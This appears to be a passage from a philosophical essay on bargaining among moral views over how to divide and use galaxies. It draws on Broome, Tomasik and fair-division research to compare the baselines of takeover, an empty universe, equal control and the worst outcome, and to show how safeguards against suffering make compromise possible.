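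That warning can be stated without an absolute zero, as two comparisons: such a future would be much better than today's world and much worse than the best one. Broome (1993) argues in *Goodness is reducible to betterness* that all talk of goodness is comparative in this way. Some other properties, such as width, do have an absolute zero, so "An electron has no width" means more than that nothing is narrower than an electron. But when we say it is a good thing that you remembered the corkscrew, we mean only that it would have been worse if you had forgotten it. When we call a life good, we may mean that it is better for the person to go on living than to die now, or that it is better that the life is lived than that it never began.

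Broome considers one candidate for a zero that doesn't reduce to a comparison. Pleasure and pain have natural zeros, so a life that contains neither, or more generally none of the things that make life good or bad, might have zero goodness. He rejects this with a version of G. E. Moore's open-question argument. Suppose someone is unconscious from birth to death. We can sensibly ask whether it would have been better if they had never lived, and might plausibly answer yes. We would then call the life bad, although it is empty. Broome concludes that wellbeing has a natural zero but goodness does not.

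Extending his argument from lives to universes removes most of the appeal of a common zero. The empty universe contains zero pleasure and zero pain on every view, but whether it is good or bad depends on what we compare it with. If we compare it with nothing at all, it is neutral on nearly every view, but only because we are comparing it with itself or something close to it. If we compare it with the 1,000 lives, it is bad on the total view and good on the other two.

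Two views that agree in their rankings might still seem to differ about what is good. Negative utilitarianism ranks the empty universe highest because nothing bad happens there, while a view that prizes untouched nature ranks it highest because something splendid survives. *Minimalist axiologies and positive lives* (Ajantaival, 2021) illustrates the first attitude with a thought experiment about a sealed box that can never affect anything outside it. On views that count only bad things, the box can't have positive value, whatever bliss it contains.

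But this difference also shows up in the rankings once we consider more outcomes. On the negative view, it makes no difference whether we add a box of bliss without suffering or destroy lifeless planets. On the nature view, destroying the planets is a disaster, and adding the box is a loss if building it uses up a planet. So if a view ranks every possible outcome, its ranking already includes much of what seemed to be missing.

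The remaining cases are pairs like the two people whose choices matched over every lottery. If there is a real difference between them, it may matter for sympathy. But it is hard to use in dividing resources, because a party could gain by describing all its outcomes as bad, and its choices would never expose the exaggeration. A real line between good and bad also wouldn't determine what happens if talks fail. If the fallback were an empty universe, though, a party that ranks an empty universe first would have nothing to gain from an agreement.

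## Views that count the use of resources as bad

A party that ranks an empty universe first is hard to fit into a division of galaxies, because it doesn't want to use any. In the galaxy case so far, each view valued only the galaxies it ran. Suppose instead that A faces C, which counts every galaxy in use as a loss, whoever uses it. C can keep its own share empty, but that doesn't stop A from using the galaxies in A's share.

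### Who objects to settling space, and to what

Some people object to settling space because they expect it to multiply suffering. Tomasik (2011), in *Risks of Astronomical Future Suffering*, estimates a chance of about 70% that settlement would cause more suffering than it prevents, not counting happiness. Settlers might spread wild animals, most of which die painful deaths soon after birth, or run detailed simulations of them. Their computers might also use learning processes similar enough to pain in animal brains to count as suffering. More generally, life on a planet captures only a tiny fraction of its star's energy. Settlers who captured more could run far more minds, so suffering would grow unless it was exceedingly rare among those minds. Settlers might also rescue animals that already suffer on other planets, but Tomasik points out that nobody has found any, and that environmentalists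 might want to leave alien habitats alone.

Anti-natalists think a settled galaxy is bad because it has inhabitants. Preservationists object to settlement because they want to keep nature untouched. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* mentions that people might band together to keep large parts of space as nature preserves. The essay gives these preserves a value of zero, but a preservationist would consider them the best thing to do with a galaxy.

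These groups can disagree sharply about Earth. In *Gains from Trade through Compromise*, Tomasik (2013) imagines deep ecologists and animal welfarists competing for control of the future. The deep ecologists want to keep ecosystems as they are, while the animal welfarists would remove most wild habitats to end the suffering in them. Both might still be happy to leave lifeless galaxies alone.

For bargaining, it matters more whether a view objects to all use of resources or only to some uses. Tomasik objects to the suffering that using resources may produce. He estimates a 30% chance that settlement would reduce suffering overall, and he expects negative utilitarians to want some computing power themselves to work out how to reduce suffering. An anti-natalist need not object to a galaxy full of machines that feel nothing, but a strict preservationist would object to the machines as much as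 to people. Strict preservationism is the only one of these views that opposes all use of resources, and it leaves A the least to offer.

### Dividing things that some people don't want

*Competitive division of a mixed manna* (Bogomolnaia, Moulin and colleagues, 2017) studies how to divide a bundle that may contain goods, burdens and things that some people like and others dislike. Everyone's utility is zero before there is anything to divide. The rule gives everyone the same budget of imaginary money and sets prices so that people's choices exactly use up the bundle. Burdens have negative prices, so taking one on earns money. If everything in the bundle is good and utilities are linear, the result is the equal-weight Nash solution measured from zero. Unequal budgets work like unequal weights.

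Once the bundle contains burdens, there are three types of problem. A problem is positive if some division puts everyone who wants any part of the bundle above zero and leaves everyone else at exactly zero. The rule then maximizes the product of gains among those who want something, and there is only one solution. A problem is null if the best that people can jointly achieve is zero for everyone, and the rule then selects that outcome. A problem is negative if every division leaves somebody below zero. The rule then spreads the loss so that everyone bears some of it, selecting efficient outcomes that are critical points of the product of losses. For two people, these are efficient outcomes where a single straight line is tangent to both the edge of the set of possible outcomes and the curve of outcomes with the same product. Minimizing the product wouldn't work, because it is zero whenever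 one person bears no loss.

In an example with two people, task a lowers person 1's utility by one unit and person 2's by two. Task b lowers person 1's utility by three units and person 2's by one. A third item, c, is worth the same to both, and its value falls step by step from 4 to −3. All three can be divided. Bogomolnaia and colleagues plot the solutions, whose values are in the table.

| Value of c | Type | Solutions (person 1, person 2) |
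|---|---|---|
| 4 | Positive | (1, 1) |
| 3 | Positive | (0.5, 0.5) |
| 2 | Null | (0, 0) |
| 1 | Negative | (−0.5, −0.5) |
| 0 | Negative | (−0.75, −1.5), (−1, −1), (−2, −0.67) |
| −1 | Negative | (−1, −2), (−1.5, −1.5), (−2, −1), (−2.5, −0.83) |
| −2 | Negative | (−2, −2), (−3, −1) |
| −3 | Negative | (−2.5, −2.5) |

The type changes at 2 because the two tasks take 2 units in total when each person does the easier one. Both people can gain if c is worth more than 2, but at least one must lose if it is worth less.

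The extra solutions are a problem because they treat the two people very differently. With six people and five burdens, there can be 31 solutions. Bogomolnaia and colleagues suggest picking the one with the largest product of losses, though they say they have no specific normative argument for it. When c is worth −1, this rule gives (−1.5, −1.5), which looks sensible. When c is worth 0, it gives (−2, −0.67), so person 1 does all of task a and a third of task b, although each person could have done the easier task with a loss of 1.

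When equal shares are the baseline, shrinking a chore can also leave someone worse off. Suppose person 1 loses 1 unit by doing chore A and 4 by doing chore B, while person 2 loses 4 by doing A and 1 by doing B. Each does the easier chore and loses 1. Now chore A shrinks to a ninth of its size. Person 2 would lose only 0.72 by doing half of each chore, so a rule that guarantees nobody does worse than an equal share can't assign all of B to person 2. Person 1 has to do at least 5/18 of B and loses at least 1.11, which is more than before. Bogomolnaia and colleagues prove that no efficient rule that gives this guarantee and selects a single solution can always avoid such results.

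If everyone dislikes the use of galaxies, they can leave them all empty, which puts everyone at zero. A problem with negative values arises only when somebody must bear a burden, such as guarding dangerous waste.

### When a view minds what others do

If we apply this rule to A and C, the problem is positive. A gets all 100 galaxies. C gets none, and the rule treats it as unharmed by giving it a utility of zero. How much C dislikes the use of galaxies makes no difference. *Dividing goods and bads under additive utilities* (Bogomolnaia, Moulin and colleagues, 2016) states this as a general property. If some people like an item and others dislike it, replacing the dislike with indifference doesn't change the result.

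That is reasonable for chores and furniture. Someone who hates pianos doesn't mind if a neighbour gets the piano. It fails for C because C's utility depends on how many galaxies are in use, not on how many C has. When A uses all 100, C's utility is −100, but the model records it as zero.

The model also leaves out the bargaining power that a party who dislikes a resource would have if the baseline gave it a share to offer or withhold. In an example from the same paper, two people like an item and a third dislikes it, and the rule splits the item between the two who like it. But if each person had started with a third of the item, the person who dislikes it could have given that share to one of the others, who would then have had two thirds instead of half.

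*Tight Asymptotic Bounds for Fair Division With Externalities* (Connor, Narayan and colleagues, 2026) uses a richer model, in which each party has a value for every item in every other party's hands. A division passes its fairness test if no one would rather swap bundles with someone else. If C minds all use equally, including its own, and uses every galaxy it holds, a swap doesn't change how many galaxies are in use. C therefore never envies A, even when A has everything, and the test misses C's complaint. The test works much better if C can hold galaxies without using them. C then envies A whenever A has more than half, and A envies C whenever C has more than half, so the only fair division is 50–50.

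This test has the advantage of needing no zero point. It depends only on the difference between having an item oneself and someone else having it, so any constant cancels. But because it is based on trading places, it already treats the parties as having equal claims, much as the equal-control baseline does. It is also hard to satisfy when there are many parties and the items are indivisible. Connor and colleagues prove that removing all envy sometimes requires disregarding a number of items that grows with the square root of the number of parties, and that disregarding a number of that order is always enough.

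Voting theorists have faced a similar problem with votes against candidates. *Proportional Committee Elections with Positive and Negative Votes* (Kraiczy, Papasotiropoulos and colleagues, 2025) describes a majority of 60 voters and a minority of 40 who together elect a committee of ten. The majority approves of two groups of candidates, one of seven and one of ten. The minority objects to the group of seven, is neutral about the majority's other ten, and approves of ten candidates of its own. Counting only approvals can elect all seven candidates the minority objects to. Subtracting disapprovals from approvals elects the majority's other ten, so the minority avoids the candidates it objects to but still gets none it approves of.

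A proportional committee would include four of the minority's own candidates, unless blocking the seven counts toward the minority's fair share of influence. Kraiczy and colleagues model both possibilities. In their symmetric model, keeping out a disliked candidate is worth as much to a voter as electing a liked one, so a group that blocks many candidates can expect fewer seats. In their asymmetric model, voters keep their claim to representation regardless of whom they have blocked, and opposition works like a tax, raising the support a candidate needs to be elected.

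C approves of no candidates, so the choice between the models matters for C. Suppose each of the 100 galaxies is a candidate for use, which A's supporters approve and C's oppose. One of the rules that Kraiczy and colleagues adapt to the symmetric model gives a voter one point for the first success, half a point for the second, a third for the third and so on. This rule puts 50 galaxies into use when the two sides have equal numbers of voters, and 60 when A has 60 voters and C has 40. In the asymmetric model, C gains nothing from a claim to representation, and can only influence the outcome by making each galaxy take up more of A's voting power.

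Kraiczy and colleagues also note that voters can waste influence on blocking candidates who never had a chance, and the same could happen to C. If A could reach only 60 of the galaxies anyway, crediting C with the 40 that stay empty would use up some of C's influence on an outcome for which A gave up nothing. To know how much C has gained, we need to know what would have happened otherwise, so we again need a baseline.

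### Takeover, emptiness and equal control

Suppose A gains 1 unit of utility for each galaxy in use and C loses 1. With x galaxies in use, their utilities are x and −x, which add up to zero. Any change that helps one hurts the other, so every outcome is efficient and no bargain can benefit both.

If the baseline is A's takeover of all 100 galaxies, A starts from 100 and will accept nothing less, so all 100 are used. If the baseline is an empty universe, C starts from 0 and will accept nothing less, so none are used. If the baseline is equal control, A uses its 50 galaxies and C keeps its 50 empty, which gives A 50 and C −50, and neither can improve on that without hurting the other. Of these baselines, only the worst-outcome point, 0 for A and −100 for C, allows both to gain. If x galaxies are used, the product of their gains is x·(100 − x), so the Nash solution is to use 50.

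With range normalization and equal weights, the sum rule again gives a tie.

So in a pure conflict, choosing an attainable baseline is the same as choosing the result.

Pure conflicts may be uncommon, however. *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive* argues that future agents are very unlikely to see value exactly where we see disvalue, and will more often value the same things we do or things to which we are indifferent. If that is right, A's adherents want something other than galaxies full of suffering, and the suffering is a side effect they might be willing to avoid.

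### What a safeguard changes

Tomasik compares such side effects to pollution. People who mind the suffering could pay others to use slightly costlier methods that don't cause it. Suppose safeguards make a galaxy that A uses worth 0.9 to A instead of 1, and −0.1 to C instead of −1. If A uses all 100 galaxies with safeguards, A gets 90 and C gets −10.

| Baseline | Start (A, C) | In use without the safeguard option | Result with the safeguard option |
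|---|---|---|---|
| A's takeover | (100, −100) | 100 | 100 in use, none safeguarded |
| Empty universe | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 in use |
| Equal control | (50, −50) | 50 | 100 in use, all safeguarded |
| Worst-outcome point | (0, −100) | 50 | 100 in use, all safeguarded |

Under equal control, safeguarding everything brings each side a gain of 40. If one safeguarded galaxy were then used without safeguards, A would gain 0.1 and C would lose 0.9, and if it were left empty, C would gain 0.1 and A would lose 0.9. Either change lowers the product. The same reasoning applies at the worst-outcome point, where each side gains 90. The sum rule with range normalization now also clearly selects safeguarding everything, which has a total of 80 in the original units, against 0 for either full unsafeguarded use or emptiness. This holds whenever A's weight is between 10% and 90%.

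Using either a takeover or an empty universe as the baseline still rules out any deal. Safeguards would leave A 10 worse off than a takeover would, and C 10 worse off than an empty universe would. In each case, the other side's potential gain of 90 makes no difference.

Few people would be certain of either default, though. Tomasik measures each side's gains relative to its chance of winning if the conflict continued until one side took everything. In his example, if ecologists and animal welfarists have equal chances, each side can expect half of what it wants. If they instead removed the 60% of wild animals that the ecologists care about least, each side might get 60% for certain. With an 80% chance for the ecologists, a 20% chance for the welfarists, and a particular curve of possible compromises, he finds that the Nash solution gives them about 88% and 34%.

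We can do the same for A and C. If A takes over with probability p, and otherwise the universe stays empty, the baseline is 100p for A and −100p for C. Safeguarding everything then gives gains of 90 − 100p for A and 100p − 10 for C. Moving away from this option loses one side nine units of utility for each unit the other gains, so it has the highest product of gains as long as neither gain is more than nine times the other. This is true for every p from 0.18 to 0.82.

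| Chance of takeover | Unsafeguarded | Safeguarded | Empty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 0 | 56 | 44 |
| 0.18 to 0.82 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 44 | 56 | 0 |
| 1 | 100 | 0 | 0 |

A's negotiators might put the chance of a takeover at 75% and C's negotiators might put it at 25%, and they could still agree on the same settlement. Negotiators for linear views, dividing galaxies that matter only to their owners, could not disagree this much and still settle. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution is more sensitive to the chance of a takeover. At 30%, for instance, it leaves about 12 galaxies empty and safeguards the rest.

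Better safeguards widen this range. If a safeguarded galaxy were worth only 0.7 to A and still meant a loss of 0.3 for C, full safeguarding would win only for p between 0.42 and 0.58. Research that makes safeguards more effective, or lets them use fewer resources, therefore makes it less important to agree on a baseline.

Safeguards also provide some protection against threats. Suppose that, under equal control, A threatens to use its 50 galaxies in a way that is worth 0.9 per galaxy to A but especially bad for C. Full safeguarding remains the Nash solution unless the threatened use is more than 8.3 times as bad for C as ordinary use, in which case A can extort permission to leave some galaxies unsafeguarded. Forethought's essay on moral public goods notes that better coordination could make groups easier to threaten, and that views focused on preventing bad things would face this risk while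 benefiting less from the coordination.

None of this helps if a view counts a safeguarded galaxy as just as bad as any other. A preservationist with such a view may still be able to trade if some places matter more to them than others. Only a view that counts every use of every galaxy as equally bad leaves nothing to trade. Suppose that ten spectacular galaxies account for 55 of C's 100 units of loss and the other 90 for 45, while A values all of them equally. If the baseline is an equal chance of a takeover and an empty universe, the Nash solution uses 75 of the ordinary galaxies and leaves 25 galaxies empty, including all ten spectacular ones. A gets 75 instead of an expected 50, and C loses 37.5 instead of an expected 50.

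### A veto or no voice

Measuring from emptiness gives C a veto, because any agreement that leaves C below zero is ruled out, however little weight C has and however small the harm. If C minded each galaxy only a thousandth as much, all 100 would still stay empty. If we measure from a takeover instead, C has no influence, because any agreement that leaves A below zero is ruled out. A could refuse safeguards that lowered its value by only a thousandth of a unit per galaxy, even if they spared C nearly all of its loss.

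The best defence of C's veto is that people who want to do something risky should need the consent of those it would harm. This argument would be strong if C's adherents were the ones who would suffer, but they mostly want to speak for others, who don't exist yet and can't be asked. A's adherents can reply that they also speak for people who don't exist yet, many of whom would be glad to live in a settled galaxy. A view on which empty galaxies are a terrible waste could also claim a veto, with full use as the baseline, and if both it and C had vetoes, no outcome would be acceptable.

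The universe might not stay empty if C stopped A. Tomasik considers the possibility that aliens would settle our part of the universe if humans didn't. Suppose that settlement causes 0.5 units of suffering if humane values guide it and 1 unit if they don't, and that humans have an even chance of losing control of the process. Human settlement then causes 0.75 units on average. If the probability that aliens would come, and cause 1 unit, is above 75%, even someone who cares only about suffering should prefer that humans settle first. Tomasik doubts that the probability is that high. Still, the example shows that anyone who uses an empty universe as the baseline because it would otherwise come about is relying on a forecast, and possibly a poor one.

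The takeover baseline is more plausible as a forecast. Tomasik expects that someone will keep developing the technology for space settlement whatever its critics do, and that those developers will end up with most of the power. He therefore advises people who want to reduce suffering to let others settle space in return for safety measures. They would give up a tiny chance of stopping settlement for a better chance of influencing how it happens.

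The figures support this advice, but C can expect little from its bargaining power alone. If the chance of a takeover is 99%, the Nash solution safeguards only about 6 of the 100 galaxies. C's loss is then 95, compared with an expected 99 if it had kept fighting. Bargaining reduces C's loss five times as much as its 1% chance of winning would have, but almost all of the harm remains.

Compensation could make both outcomes less extreme. Suppose A can also do something C wants, such as ending some existing source of suffering, and that this is worth 20 to C and lowers A's total by 5. Starting from emptiness, A could compensate C in this way for not using its veto, then safeguard and use all 100 galaxies, which would leave A at 85 and C at 10. Starting from a takeover, C would have to give A something worth at least 10 in return for the safeguards. Tomasik suggests that negative utilitarians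 could offer stars and planets they would otherwise have had a chance of controlling, but if the takeover is certain, they have none to offer. A right to compensation is therefore useful to A or C only if the other side has something to offer, and C is much more likely to have nothing.

Views can also agree to leave the universe empty when emptiness is nobody's baseline. Suppose ten views control ten galaxies each. Each view gains 1 from using one of its own galaxies and loses 0.2 for every galaxy in use anywhere. Using a galaxy gives its owner a net gain of 0.8, so each view acting alone uses all ten, and all of them end up at −10. If they agree to leave every galaxy empty, they all end up at 0. No view has a veto here, but the ten views' mild objections to using a galaxy add up to 2, which is more than the 1 its owner gains. An empty universe is then what Forethought calls a moral public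 good, something that many people value for moral reasons but none would provide alone. Each view would still do better by using its own galaxies while the others leave theirs empty, so the agreement needs enforcement.

For an arbitrator dividing the future among views, the objections to the veto and takeover baselines seem about equally serious, because both baselines ignore how much the losing side cares and how much weight it has. The worst-outcome point avoids both objections. If C has 1% of the weight, the Nash solution from that point safeguards 10 of the 100 galaxies and leaves A free to use the other 90. With 5% of the weight, C gets 50 galaxies safeguarded, and with 10% it gets all of them. A small minority can therefore obtain a lot when meeting its demands takes little from others, but it can't stop everyone else.

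*The Proportional Veto Principle for Approval Ballots* (2025) applies a related idea to elections. It evaluates voting rules by how large a share of the voters can disapprove of the result despite being flexible, meaning they approve many of the candidates. A rule that protects flexible voters would give C some protection if C accepts safeguarded use, and little or none if C rejects every use. This is a reasonable way to treat people who might otherwise exaggerate their objections, but it is harsher on a strict preservationist, who may be sincere. At the worst-outcome point, a strict preservationist view with 1% of the weight gets one galaxy left empty, and the other 99 are used.
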